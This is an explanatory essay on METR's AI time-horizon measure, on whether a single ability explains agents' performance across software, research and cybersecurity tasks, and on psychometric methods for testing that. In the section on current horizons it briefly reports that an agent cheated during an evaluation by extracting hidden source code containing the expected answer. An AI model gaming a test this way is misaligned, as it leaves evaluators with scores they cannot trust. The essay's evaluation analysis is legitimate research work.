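# One ability or several: do AI time horizons measure a single skill across kinds of tasks?

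## What is a time horizon fit, and where does it assume one ability?

A time horizon measures an AI agent's capability in units of human working time. An agent here is an AI model together with the software that lets it use tools and act over many steps. If skilled people typically need two hours for a certain sort of task, and an agent completes such tasks half the time, the agent's 50% time horizon is two hours. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) introduced the measure in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* for METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems. They found that the horizon of the leading models had doubled about every seven months since 2019. METR's chart of these horizons has become one of the best-known pictures of AI progress, and Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, credit it with helping to spur calls for a slowdown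 in AI development.

The human time in the definition stands for the difficulty of the work, not how long an agent runs. Agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, according to METR's running tracker of results, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*.

Each agent gets one horizon, calculated from tasks in software engineering, machine learning research, cybersecurity and general reasoning. Pooling these domains makes sense only if one underlying ability determines how well agents do in all of them, and if tasks that take humans the same amount of time are about equally hard for agents in every domain. Either condition could fail without the other, and they enter the calculation at different points.

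### Tasks, people and runs

The original study used 170 tasks from three suites. Software Atomic Actions (SWAA) consists of 66 single steps that take a person between 1 and 30 seconds, such as picking which of four files most likely contains a password. METR wrote these to measure models as weak as GPT-2, which fail at anything longer. HCAST (Human-Calibrated Autonomy Software Tasks) supplied 97 tasks that take a person between 1 minute and 30 hours. The shortest involve work like looking up a fact on Wikipedia, while the longest can involve writing custom code for a graphics processor or finding a subtle bug in a large software library. RE-Bench adds seven open-ended problems in machine learning research, such as repairing a language model after someone has scrambled the numbers that represent its vocabulary. METR counts each of these seven as an eight-hour task.

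To time the HCAST and RE-Bench tasks, METR hired professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, with about five years of experience on average. Its own staff timed the SWAA steps in a purpose-built app, because the ordinary set-up adds seconds or tens of seconds of overhead. The original study used more than 800 attempts, totalling 2,529 hours. Except in RE-Bench, a task's human time is the geometric mean of the times of successful attempts, which is their average on a logarithmic scale. In RE-Bench, people had eight hours to score as high as they could, and the average score of those who spent seven to nine hours became the pass mark.

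Human time is therefore how long a skilled outsider takes when they succeed. Kwa and colleagues warn that leaving out failed attempts probably makes the ratings of long tasks too low, since people often fail at those more than half the time. Familiarity with the work also affects the times. Contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the maintainers of METR's own code repository to resolve a few real issues from it. The contractors on software tasks also had more experience than those on machine learning or cybersecurity tasks, so an "hour" may not represent quite the same amount of work across domains.

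Agents attempt the same tasks from the same instructions, about eight times per task in the original study and six in METR's current procedure. A program scores every attempt. For tasks with continuous scores, METR counts an attempt as a success if it reaches a threshold set at human performance. The results form a table with a row for each agent, a column for each task, and the number of successes and failures in each cell.

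In January 2026 METR released Time Horizon 1.1, a larger version of the collection with 228 tasks. METR added 73 tasks from HCAST, removed 15 and revised 53. The number of tasks rated at eight hours or more rose from 14 to 31, but METR had measured human times for only five of those 31 and estimated the rest. Nguyen and Fithian report that 29% of the human times in the whole collection are expert estimates, not measurements. The 228 tasks fall into 79 "task families", groups of closely similar tasks.

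### From the table to a horizon

For each agent, METR fits a curve that relates the chance of success to human time:

p = σ(β(log h − log t))

Here p is the chance that the agent completes a task, t is the task's human time, and h is the agent's horizon. The logistic function σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)) turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. With logarithms to base 2, log h − log t is the number of doublings from the task's human time to the horizon. When t equals h, this difference is zero and p = σ(0) = 1/2, so h is the 50% horizon. Each doubling of human time lowers the log-odds of success, ln(p/(1 − p)), by the slope β.

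Suppose an agent has a 50% horizon of two hours and a slope of 0.6. A one-hour task is one doubling below the horizon, so the agent's fitted chance of success is σ(0.6), or about 65%. The chance falls to 35% at four hours and 23% at eight hours. The 80% horizon is the human time at which the fitted chance is 80%. Solving σ(x) = 0.8 gives x = ln 4, about 1.39, and dividing by 0.6 gives 2.3 doublings, a factor of about five. This agent's 80% horizon is therefore about 24 minutes.

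The ratio between the 50% and 80% horizons depends only on the slope. Kwa and colleagues found 80% horizons four to six times shorter than 50% horizons, which corresponds to slopes between roughly 0.54 and 0.69 per doubling of task length. With a steeper slope, an agent would go quickly from near-certain success to near-certain failure as tasks get longer. If the slope is shallow, the time a task takes humans is a poor predictor of whether the agent can do it.

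The 50% success rate at the horizon is an average over tasks, and it rarely means that the agent has an even chance on each one. METR tested an agent built on OpenAI's GPT-5, whose horizon it then put at about 2 hours and 17 minutes. Among tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, the agent succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Tasks that take people a similar time evidently differ a good deal in how hard they are for that agent. If the same tasks were easy for every agent, human time would merely be an imprecise measure of difficulty, but if different agents found different tasks easy, a single ability might not be enough to explain their results.

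### Where measured horizons stand

The January 2026 release gives these values, with wide confidence intervals:

| Model | 50% horizon (minutes) | Confidence interval (minutes) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023 version) | 3.5 | 1.6–6.9 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 60 | 32–106 |
| o3 | 121 | 74–201 |
| GPT-5 | 214 | 117–480 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 320 | 170–729 |

Two months later, in a note on modelling assumptions, METR (2026) reported that fixing a mistake in its fitting procedure had lowered the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 20%. METR also warned that results become more sensitive to analysis choices as agents come to solve most of the suite. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, a third-party summary, gives a corrected horizon of about 12 hours for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, originally about 14.5, and at least 16 hours for an early version of Claude Mythos Preview.

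The suite also stops measuring horizons reliably at about sixteen hours, and METR's tracker labels any higher value unreliable. To locate the 50% point, the fit needs a good number of tasks that the agent fails, and the strongest agents fail few. Their horizons therefore depend on the longest tasks, for which METR mostly has estimates of how long humans take.

Scoring adds further uncertainty. When METR (2026) evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, the measurement depended heavily on how METR treated cheating. In one task, the agent extracted hidden source code that gave the expected answer.

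*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), an update METR published on 20 November 2026, adds much longer and more open-ended tasks, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which relays an account in MIT Technology Review. Recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week, according to Faisal's *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (2026), which relays a report in The Information. Both accounts are second-hand, so the week is best taken as a rough figure. Newsroom America also reports that models did worse on tasks that call for judgement. In its account, METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and METR's staff considered none of the designs useful.

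### What the fit takes from test theory

METR's equation is a modified form of item response theory (IRT), a set of statistical models from educational and psychological testing. IRT uses a table of right and wrong answers to estimate two unobserved quantities, each person's ability and each question's difficulty. When IRT is applied to AI, agents replace the people and tasks replace the questions.

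In the Rasch model, the simplest member of the group, the chance of success depends only on the gap between ability and difficulty:

p = σ(a(θ − b))

Here θ is the agent's ability, b is the task's difficulty, and the slope a is the same for every task. An agent with a higher θ has a better chance on every task, and a task with a higher b is harder for every agent. The two-parameter model gives each task its own slope. A small advantage in ability makes a large difference to the chance of success when the slope is steep, but strong and weak agents perform about equally well when it is shallow. As long as every slope is positive, the more able agent still has the better chance on every task.

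METR's model differs from the two-parameter model in three ways, which Kwa and colleagues describe in an appendix. First, it uses the logarithm of human time as a task's difficulty instead of estimating difficulty from the agents' results. Second, ability is therefore in the same units, as the logarithm of h, and needs no separate conversion into hours and minutes. Third, each agent has its own slope, whereas the two-parameter model gives each task its own.

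Kwa and colleagues give practical reasons for this. Ordinary IRT estimates task difficulties from all the agents' results together, so adding one agent can shift the others' ability scores. With human time as the difficulty, METR can compute each agent's horizon separately. There are also far fewer agents than tasks, so fitting one slope per agent instead of one per task leaves fewer numbers to estimate.

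If the slope can vary between agents, their ranking can change with task length. Suppose agent A has a horizon of 2 hours and a slope of 0.4, and agent B has a horizon of 1.5 hours and a slope of 0.8. On a 15-minute task, B has the higher fitted chance of success, 89% against 77%. On an eight-hour task, A leads by 31% to 13%. The original fit describes each agent by these two numbers, so the ranking can depend on a task's length but not on its subject.

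Nguyen and Fithian tested a simpler variant, taken from METR's research on modelling assumptions, in which all agents share one slope. On tasks held out of the fitting, it beat the original on 11 of 12 measures of predictive accuracy. The agents' curves also no longer cross, so the agent with the longer horizon has the better chance of success at every task length.

Nguyen and Fithian also restore the estimated difficulties that METR left out. In their fullest model, a task's difficulty is the sum of a curve in human time, a shift for the task's family and a shift for the task itself. The curve, or conversion function, translates human time into difficulty for agents. METR's equation assumes this function is a straight line in log time.

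### One horizon and no term for the domain

The basic equation uses only a task's human time and whether the agent completed it. The agent from the earlier example, with a two-hour horizon and a slope of 0.6, therefore has a fitted chance of 35% on a four-hour task in either cybersecurity or software engineering. If it actually completes 60% of cybersecurity tasks of that length and 10% of software tasks, and there are equal numbers of each, the average is still 35% and the curve passes through the same point. The difference between the domains becomes part of the scatter around the curve, along with the effects of luck and badly estimated human times.

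Such a gap has more than one possible cause. Four-hour cybersecurity tasks may be easier than four-hour software tasks for every agent. One ability would then be enough, and the mistake would be using the same conversion function for both domains. Or this agent may be unusually good at cybersecurity compared with another agent that has the same horizon, in which case no single number could describe both agents. Telling these explanations apart requires comparing this agent with others in both domains.

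Estimating the difficulties still assumes one ability. In Nguyen and Fithian's model, a task can be harder than its human time suggests, but it is harder for every agent, and each agent still has one ability. Their checklist for judging whether horizons measure what people take them to measure includes whether one number for difficulty and one for capability describe the results well, or whether more numbers would fit significantly better. They assume that one number for each is enough and go on to examine the conversion function.

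METR does not present its horizon as valid for all work. It states on its tracker that the tasks are mainly software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and that it expects horizons to vary greatly across domains. This caution is mostly about work outside the task suite. Within the suite, METR fits one curve per agent across all domains.

### Task families are narrower than domains

METR's data group tasks into families, but the families are much too small to represent kinds of ability. One HCAST family consists of crossword puzzles, with a 3-by-3 grid in one task and a 5-by-5 grid in another. The 97 HCAST tasks in the original study came from 46 families, and families in the current collection have on average fewer than three tasks. A domain such as cybersecurity includes many families with quite different contents.

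METR uses families mainly to stop near-duplicate tasks from dominating the result. Agents' results are correlated within a family, so METR weights each task in a family of n tasks by 1/√n. A family of nine tasks then counts as much as three separate tasks. When METR calculates confidence intervals, it also randomly draws whole families before drawing individual tasks and runs, because a different choice of families could have changed the horizon.

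An agent that can make a small crossword will probably manage a slightly larger one because the two tasks require nearly the same steps, so that correlation is not evidence of a separate reasoning ability. Evidence of a domain-wide ability would have to span task families. For example, agents that do better than their horizon predicts on one group of cybersecurity tasks would also have to do so on dissimilar ones. The family term in Nguyen and Fithian's model cannot capture this pattern either, because it changes the difficulty of a whole family by the same amount for every agent.

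## What would it mean for agents to have one ability or several?

Agents have one ability, in the statistical sense, if a single number per agent is enough to explain how well they do on every task, apart from luck. Statisticians call such data unidimensional. An agent's time horizon in each domain is then an increasing function of its number, so the agents rank in the same order in software, cybersecurity and every other domain.

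### The definition in test theory

Stout (2002), in *Psychometrics*, defines a unidimensional test by two conditions on an unobserved number θ. Under monotonicity, a person with a higher θ never has a lower chance of answering any question correctly. Under local independence, among people with the same θ, success on one question gives no information about success on another. The probability that a randomly chosen person produces a particular pattern of right and wrong answers u₁, …, uₙ is then

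P(u₁, …, uₙ) = ∫ P(u₁ | θ) × … × P(uₙ | θ) f(θ) dθ

where f describes how θ varies across the population. For AI, local independence means that once we know an agent's θ, hearing that it solved one hacking challenge should not change our estimate of its chance on the next.

Without monotonicity, any set of results would fit the definition. Stout recounts a proof by Suppes and Zanotti that a single number could then explain them all. If each person's answers are written as a string of ones and zeros, the string can be read as the binary digits of one number. That number gives every answer perfectly, but a person with a higher number is not more able in any useful sense. Monotonicity rules out this construction by requiring that more ability never hurts performance on any task.

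An agent's horizon in a domain is the human time at which its average chance of success, over the domain's tasks with that human time, falls to 50%. If the chance of success on each task rises with θ, so does this average, and an agent with a higher θ therefore has a longer horizon. In symbols, h_d = g_d(θ), where h_d is the horizon in domain d and g_d is an increasing function that can differ between domains.

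The definition requires only that some one-ability model fits the results, so, as Stout stresses, the failure of one particular model does not settle the matter. If METR's straight line in log time fits badly, the true relationship may be a curve. METR's original equation allows slightly more than one ability, because each agent has its own slope, so an agent that does better than another on short tasks can do worse on long ones.

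Successes and failures also only rank agents by ability. Stout (1989) points out in *A New Item Response Theory Modeling Approach with Applications to Unidimensionality Assessment* that any transformation of θ that preserves the order is an equally acceptable scale unless something outside the test favours one. For time horizons, the outside scale is the time people take to complete the tasks. The results can show that one agent is more able than another, but the claim that its horizon is eight times as long depends on how human time relates to difficulty.

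### Two agents in two domains

Suppose agent P has a software horizon of 1 hour and agent Q has one of 8 hours. Both also attempt computer-use tasks, in which an agent works through a graphical interface as a person would. Here are three invented sets of results:

| P's computer-use horizon | Q's computer-use horizon | Abilities needed | Relation between the domains |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 minute | 8 minutes | One | Shifted conversion function |
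| 1 minute | 2 minutes | One | Different rate of conversion |
| 8 minutes | 1 minute | Two | None that holds for both agents |

If the agents' computer-use horizons are 1 and 8 minutes, both are 60 times shorter than in software, and Q's is still eight times as long as the other agent's. One ability explains all four horizons if a minute of computer use is as hard for agents as an hour of software work. The conversion function then has the same shape in both domains, shifted by a factor of 60.

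If the computer-use horizons are 1 and 2 minutes, no fixed factor converts software horizons into computer-use horizons. Q's software horizon is three doublings longer than P's, but its computer-use horizon is only one doubling longer. One ability could still explain both results, because Q leads in both domains. Each doubling of human time in computer use would then have to add as much difficulty as three doublings in software. An agent's computer-use horizon in minutes would be the cube root of its software horizon in hours, so an agent with a 64-hour software horizon would have a 4-minute computer-use horizon. If software horizons doubled every seven months, computer-use horizons would double every 21 months.

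If P's computer-use horizon is 8 minutes and Q's is 1 minute, the order reverses. No increasing function can turn 1 hour into 8 minutes and 8 hours into 1 minute. Each agent therefore needs a second number, although the reversal does not show what that number represents. P may have had more training on screenshots or may have better software for controlling a mouse.

The large gaps in time horizon that METR and others have measured between domains are therefore not, by themselves, evidence of different abilities. They are evidence only if they differ between agents in a way that changes the agents' order from one domain to another, and if that change is too large to be noise. The confidence intervals for GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5, for instance, overlap widely, so if those two swapped places in another domain, chance could well be the reason.

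An identical ranking does not prove that agents use one skill for everything. Coding and judgement could be separate skills that happen to improve together in every new agent. One number would still predict the results, so there would be one ability in the statistical sense.

### When a task needs several skills

Multidimensional IRT gives each agent a number for each of several abilities. Its two main forms differ in whether strength in one ability can make up for weakness in another.

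Consider a research task that requires coding and also judgement about which experiments are worth running. Call an agent's abilities in these θ_c and θ_j. In a compensatory model, they add up:

p = σ(a_c θ_c + a_j θ_j − b)

The weights a_c and a_j measure how much the task depends on each skill, and b is its difficulty. A non-compensatory model has a separate difficulty for each skill and multiplies the chances of meeting each requirement:

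p = σ(a_c(θ_c − b_c)) × σ(a_j(θ_j − b_j))

Suppose all the weights are 1, b is 2, and b_c and b_j are both 0. An all-round agent has 1 for coding and 1 for judgement, while a coding specialist has 3 and −1. Both have a total of 2, so the compensatory model gives each a 50% chance. The non-compensatory model gives the all-rounder 53% and the specialist 26%. If the specialist's coding improves from 3 to 5, its chance rises to 88% in the compensatory model but only to 27% in the non-compensatory model. *Using Multidimensional Item Response Theory to Evaluate Educational and Psychological Tests* (Ackerman, Gierl and Walker, 2003) explains that the product can never exceed its smallest factor. Here, that factor is the specialist's 27% chance of showing good enough judgement.

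The specialist's better coding did help a little, which is why Hattie, Krakowski and colleagues (1996), in *An Assessment of Stout's Index of Essential Unidimensionality*, prefer the name "partially compensatory" for this model. They also describe a disjunctive form, in which strength in any one ability is enough to pass. That form would suit, for example, a task that an agent can complete either by writing a script or by reading a long document carefully.

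Some school mathematics problems require several skills at once. Tamano, Hino and Mochihashi (2025), in *Misspecifying Non-Compensatory as Compensatory IRT*, give the equation x/5 + 3/10 = 2x, which a pupil can solve only by knowing both how to handle fractions and how to rearrange equations. Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025), in *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*, apply similar reasoning to AI, rating tasks and systems on a common set of scales. In their illustration, a system with abilities of 1, 2, 4 and 2 faces a task with demands of 0, 4, 1 and 0. They predict that the system will fail because its ability on the second scale is 2 and the task demands 4, however far it exceeds the other demands.

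For research tasks, the choice is less obvious. Perfect code is useless if the experiment is pointless, which favours the non-compensatory form. But an agent that can easily run hundreds of experiments might make up for poor judgement by trying many ideas, at least when a program scores the results.

Two skills can also behave exactly like one ability. If every task depends on coding and judgement in the same proportions, the weighted sum a_c θ_c + a_j θ_j is the same for all tasks, so a single number describes each agent. A compensatory model needs a second dimension only when the proportions vary, for example if cybersecurity tasks depend more on one skill and research tasks more on the other.

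In *What We Talk About When We Talk About LLM Planning*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave 11 language models 1,040 planning problems of eight types, under three conditions that allowed different amounts of reasoning. A non-compensatory statistical model, in which strength in one ability cannot make up for weakness in another, predicted 86.1% of held-out answers correctly with two abilities, compared with 84.7% with one. One ability concerned immediate steps, such as whether an action is possible in the current state, and the other concerned the overall structure of a problem, such as whether a goal is reachable. Larger language models with longer reasoning were better at immediate steps but hardly any better at overall structure.

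The compensatory version with two abilities also scored 84.7%, and Huang and colleagues infer that strength in one ability cannot fully offset weakness in the other. But they give both abilities equal weight in every problem, so only the sum of the two affects the predictions. This makes the version mathematically equivalent to the one-ability model, so it could hardly have scored higher. Their one-ability model is also restrictive because it gives all problems the same slope. General improvement may have only a weak effect on problems about overall structure, much as Q's eightfold lead in software could shrink to a twofold lead in computer use. The study gives some evidence for two planning abilities, but the evidence would be stronger if some AI models ranked above others on one kind of problem and below them on the other.

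Choosing the wrong form distorts skill estimates most for agents with uneven skills. Tamano and colleagues review studies that fitted compensatory models to simulated data in which every skill was necessary. On average, the fitted models did almost as well as the correct ones, especially when the skills were strongly correlated. But for people who were strong in one skill and weak in another, they substantially underestimated the stronger skill. If most agents are about equally good at coding and judgement, their results will provide little evidence about which form is right, and most of the error will be in the estimates for the few uneven agents.

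### Human time is a separate matter

Nguyen and Fithian's checklist helps to separate the number of abilities from problems with human time. It has five questions. Two ask whether the tasks represent real work, and whether human time has a consistent meaning and is well measured. The other three are easy to confuse:

- **Do two numbers suffice?** The two are an agent's ability and a task's difficulty. Human time plays no part in this.
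- **Does human time predict difficulty?** Nguyen and Fithian call this predictiveness. If it fails, one agent can have a much longer horizon than another and yet barely differ from it in its chance of success on any task.
- **Do equal jumps mean the same thing everywhere?** They call this comparability. A tenfold increase in horizon should represent about the same gain in ability wherever it starts.

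They assume that two numbers suffice and test predictiveness and comparability on METR's tasks. Human time predicts difficulty well over the whole range, but their estimated function for converting time to difficulty is nearly flat between about 2 and 30 minutes. Tasks in that range are about equally hard for agents, so a small gain in ability can move an agent's horizon across most of the range. Raising the horizon from 3 to 30 minutes is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

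These results leave the number of abilities open, because human time can be a poor guide to difficulty even if one ability explains all the results. Nguyen and Fithian cite METR's work on video understanding, where human time had little correlation with agents' success, and note that a single scale of difficulty may still be useful there. One could then report ability itself instead of hours. Nguyen and Fithian did this for METR's suite, and after rescaling, the abilities matched METR's published horizons almost exactly (R² = 0.996). They suggest that METR's fit may in effect be measuring ability more than a true time horizon.

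Conversely, human time might predict success very well within software and within computer use, even though P leads in one and Q in the other. Each domain would then have a sound time scale, but no single ability would explain performance in both.

Nguyen and Fithian check whether short and long tasks are comparable, using one conversion function for the whole suite. The same question arises between domains. When P and Q both have computer-use horizons 60 times shorter than their software horizons, a one-hour horizon indicates a different level of ability in each domain, even though the agents differ along only one ability.

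### One dominant ability is usually enough

Few real tests would pass the strict definition, because almost every task has some peculiarity that suits certain agents, and each peculiarity would count as another dimension. METR's data show signs of this. Nguyen and Fithian found that when one agent attempted the same task repeatedly, the runs were all successes or all failures in 83% of cases. The figure would be about 60% if runs were independent and the chance of success depended only on the agent and the task's human time. Part of the excess is because some tasks are harder for every agent than expected from their human time. But Nguyen and Fithian also allow for effects specific to each pairing of agent and task, since the agent's ability and the task's difficulty do not capture everything about the pairing.

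Stout's 1989 report offers a looser standard, essential unidimensionality, which requires one dominant ability but allows for minor ones. Under strict local independence, results on any two questions have zero covariance among people with the same θ. Stout requires only that the size of these covariances, averaged over all pairs of questions, shrink towards zero as the test gets longer.

One of his examples is a mathematics test in which questions 2, 4, 8, 16 and so on test verbal skill. Only 10 of the first 1,024 questions are verbal, and their share keeps falling as the test gets longer, so the test is essentially unidimensional. It would not be if every tenth question were verbal, because about 1% of all pairs would then consist of two verbal questions, however long the test became, and their shared dependence on verbal skill would never average out.

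Another example, a reading test with many paragraphs and five questions on each, closely resembles METR's task families. Familiarity with a paragraph's subject helps with its five questions, so a strict count would include a separate dimension for every paragraph, plus reading ability. But each question shares its paragraph with only four others, so in a long test, pairs of questions from the same paragraph are a tiny fraction of all pairs. Stout therefore counts one essential dimension, reading ability. If METR's 79 families were equal in size, fewer than 1% of the pairs among its 228 tasks would come from the same family.

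A domain such as cybersecurity is much larger than a single type of task such as crosswords. If cybersecurity made up a fifth of a suite, about 4% of all pairs would consist of two cybersecurity tasks, and adding more tasks in the same proportions would not reduce that share. An agent's special strength across cybersecurity therefore cannot count as a minor peculiarity in the way that a special strength at crosswords can. However, the definition concerns a test that keeps getting longer, so deciding how much unevenness is tolerable in a suite of 228 tasks takes statistical tests and some judgement about the size of the effect.

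### The answer depends on which agents are in the comparison

The number of abilities depends on both the tasks and who attempts them. Stout notes that the same test can be unidimensional for one group of people and not for another, because dimensions come from the way tasks and test-takers interact. Zhou and colleagues similarly note that, for AI, the factors researchers extract from scores depend strongly on which systems and benchmarks they include.

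The range of ability in the group has a particularly strong effect. Winsteps' *Dimensionality*, a page in the manual for a program that fits Rasch models, warns that the share of variance a model explains depends on how widely the people and the questions are spread. To see how much this can matter for agents, suppose each agent's log horizon in a domain is the sum of its general ability and a separate leaning towards or away from that domain, and that these leanings have a standard deviation of half a doubling.

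Suppose agents' leanings toward particular domains have a standard deviation of half a doubling, both over a decade of models and among models released in a single month. The correlation between horizons in two domains is the variance of general ability divided by the total variance. Over the decade, general ability might have a standard deviation of three doublings, so the correlation would be 9/(9 + 0.25), or about 0.97, and the two horizons would appear to measure the same thing. Within the month, general ability might have a standard deviation of only half a doubling, so the correlation would be 0.25/(0.25 + 0.25), or 0.5, and agents would often change rank from one domain to the other.

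Data from a longer period does not always strengthen the case for a single ability, though. If developers change what they train for, new agents may do better in some domains and worse in others than older agents of similar general ability. Pooling agents from different years would then add a dimension that is absent among agents released in the same month.

The right comparison depends on the purpose. Leanings of half a doubling would hardly be visible on a chart of progress over many years, but they would account for half the variance in horizons for someone choosing among this month's agents for security work.

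## How is the number of abilities tested?

Researchers test whether agents need more than one ability by removing the effect of general ability from the results and looking for a pattern in what remains, such as some agents doing better than expected on a wide range of hacking tasks. Psychologists developed the standard methods for tests taken by hundreds or thousands of people. With only a few dozen agents, these methods can miss a real second ability or find dozens of abilities in pure noise.

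### Factor analysis and principal components

Factor analysis starts from a table with a row for each agent and a column for each domain or task. The columns might contain log horizons in software, research, cybersecurity and reasoning. The analyst calculates the correlation between each pair of columns and tries to explain all the correlations with a few unobserved variables, called factors. In the simplest version, one general factor influences every column, and the remaining variation in each column is specific to that column. *The Bi-factor Method* (Holzinger and Swineford, 1937) credits this version to the psychologist Charles Spearman.

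Each column's correlation with the general factor is its loading, and the correlation between two columns is the product of their loadings. If the loadings of software, research and cybersecurity are 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7, the three correlations are 0.72, 0.63 and 0.56. The analyst works backwards from the correlations:

a₁² = r₁₂ r₁₃ / r₂₃ = 0.72 × 0.63 / 0.56 = 0.81

This recovers the software loading of 0.9. Three domains give three correlations and three unknown loadings, so one general factor can fit almost any results from them. A fourth domain adds three correlations but only one loading, which makes it possible to test whether a single factor is enough. If reasoning has a loading of 0.6 and cybersecurity has a loading of 0.7, their correlation should be the product, 0.42. An observed correlation of 0.7 would mean the two domains share something beyond the general factor.

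Principal component analysis is a related method that doesn't separately model the variation specific to each column. It finds the weighted sum of the columns that varies most across agents, then the one that varies most among those uncorrelated with the first, and so on. These sums are the components, and the variance of each is called its eigenvalue. If every column has a variance of 1, the eigenvalues add up to the number of columns. With four domains and a correlation of 0.8 between every pair, the first eigenvalue is 1 + 3 × 0.8 = 3.4, or 85% of the total, and the other three are 0.2 each.

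Principal components mix measurement error with ability because they account for all the variance, not only the variance the columns share. This is one reason Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, criticises researchers who treat such components as capabilities of language models. A first component with 85% of the variance shows that agents with long horizons in one domain tend to have long horizons in the others. The remaining 15% could be noise, real strengths in particular domains, or both.

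### Parallel analysis

An old rule of thumb, associated with the psychologist Henry Kaiser, keeps every component with an eigenvalue above 1, because such a component accounts for more variance than a single column. But in a finite sample, even unrelated columns correlate somewhat by chance, which pushes some eigenvalues above 1. Horn (1965) proposed subtracting this chance contribution in *A rationale and test for the number of factors in factor analysis*.

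In Horn's method, which later researchers called parallel analysis, the analyst generates many tables of random numbers the same size as the real one and calculates the eigenvalues of each. The analyst then compares the first real eigenvalue with the first random ones, the second with the second, and so on. The threshold can be either the mean of the random eigenvalues or a chosen percentile, according to the documentation for *hornpa*, a program that runs the method. Horn's own example had 297 people and 65 measures of ability. Kaiser's rule gave 16 factors and Horn's method gave 9, according to John McArdle's note on the paper for Psychometrika.

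The version of METR's table that Nguyen and Fithian analysed has a much less favourable shape, with 26 agents and 228 tasks. If each task is a column, at most 25 eigenvalues can be above zero, and they must add up to 228. In random data, they would range from about 4 to 16, so Kaiser's rule would find 25 factors where there are none. Parallel analysis avoids this mistake, but a real factor would need an eigenvalue of about 16, or 7% of the total variance, to be detected.

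Combining the tasks into four domain scores creates a different problem. If the first eigenvalue is 3.4, the other three add up to 0.6. The second eigenvalue of a random table with 26 rows and four columns is around 1, so parallel analysis would indicate a single factor even if all the remaining variance came from real strengths in particular domains. A better comparison would use tables simulated from a fitted one-ability model, which have an equally large first factor. If one ability is enough, the second eigenvalue of the real data should be no larger than chance would produce in the simulated tables.

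### Residual correlations

Wendy Yen's Q3 statistic, which she introduced in 1984, looks for leftover patterns between pairs of tasks. The analyst first fits a one-ability model. Each result then has a residual, the outcome minus the fitted chance of success:

d = y − p

An agent with a 35% chance of completing a task has a residual of 0.65 if it succeeds and −0.35 if it fails. Q3 for two tasks is the correlation between their residuals across all agents. If one ability explains the results, local independence means that Q3 should be close to zero.

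A high Q3 can mean either that two tasks draw on an additional ability or only that one nearly repeats the other (Christensen, Makransky and Horton, 2017, *Critical Values for Yen's Q3*). In the paper's example, a person who can walk several miles can also walk one mile, so the answers to two questions about walking are linked whatever else the questionnaire measures. METR's crosswords are linked in the same way, so a search for a cybersecurity ability has to compare tasks from different families.

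Researchers also disagree about the cut-off above which a correlation is too high. Christensen and colleagues found published cut-offs from 0.1 to 0.7, often with no justification. They simulated 10,000 tables without any extra dependence for each of 204 set-ups, and found that the largest correlation to arise by chance depended on the numbers of people and questions. They recommend setting the cut-off for each new study by simulating data from its fitted model.

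They also recommend judging each correlation against the average for the whole table, because Q3 has a negative bias. An agent's ability is estimated from the same results as its residuals, so its positive and negative residuals roughly cancel out. With n columns of equal variance, this makes the average correlation between residuals about −1/(n − 1), which is negligible for 228 tasks but −1/3 for four domain scores. Even a residual correlation of zero between two of the four domains could therefore mean that they share something beyond that ability.

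METR's 228 tasks form 25,878 pairs. With 26 agents, a correlation between unrelated residuals has a standard deviation of about 0.2, so roughly 4,000 pairs would exceed the common cut-off of 0.2 by chance. Averages over many pairs are more informative. If cybersecurity is a separate ability, residuals should correlate more strongly, on average, between cybersecurity tasks from different families than between cybersecurity and software tasks. Simulations from the one-ability model can show how large a difference chance would produce.

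### The bifactor model

Holzinger and Swineford extended Spearman's scheme by adding group factors, each of which influences only some of the tests. In this bifactor model, an agent's score x on task i in domain d would be

x = λ_G G + λ_d F_d + e

where G is the agent's general ability, F_d is its separate strength in the domain, and e is specific to the task. The loadings λ_G and λ_d measure how strongly the task depends on each, and the factors are uncorrelated.

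Holzinger and Swineford demonstrated the method on 14 tests with 355 people. They used tests from different groups to estimate each test's loading on the general factor, since such tests share only that factor. They then subtracted its contribution from all the correlations and looked for groups of tests that were still correlated. The general factor accounted for 27.7% of the total variance, while verbal ability, mental speed and motor speed accounted for 8.6%, 7.9% and 6.0%. The rest was specific to single tests or due to unreliable measurement. The general factor was also what Spearman's visual perception tests measured, so it was general only in the sense that those 14 tests shared it.

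The usual summary of a bifactor model is the explained common variance, the general factor's share of the variance that tasks have in common:

ECV = Σλ_G² / (Σλ_G² + Σλ_d²)

For the 14 tests, this is 27.7 out of 50.2, or 55%. *Impact of Sampling Variability When Estimating the Explained Common Variance* (Andersson and Luo, 2022) reports a suggested threshold of 70% to 80% for treating a test as having one dimension. It also shows that the estimate has considerable sampling error. In its simulation of a 35-question test with a true share of 61.5%, the standard error was 3.1 percentage points with 200 people and 1.1 points with 1,600. Extrapolating to 26 agents gives about 9 points, so an estimate of 75% would have a confidence interval from roughly 58% to 92%.

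A single score can still be useful when the general factor's share is below the threshold. In *Multidimensionality and Structural Coefficient Bias in Structural Equation Modeling*, Reise, Scheines and colleagues (2013) fitted one factor to data that had several factors and measured how much this distorted the general factor's relation to an outside outcome. With nine questions in three groups, they estimated a true coefficient of 0.50 as 0.45 when the general factor had half the common variance and as 0.35 when it had a fifth. With 18 questions in six groups, the estimates were 0.47 and 0.41. They were closer because a larger share of the question pairs came from different groups, so the group factors distorted a smaller share of the correlations. By analogy, a pooled horizon might measure general capability well and still predict an agent's cybersecurity results poorly.

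The general factor also explains a larger share of the variance when the agents in the sample differ widely in general ability, even if their relative strengths and weaknesses in particular domains stay the same size. For time horizons, it is therefore more useful to measure those strengths and weaknesses directly.

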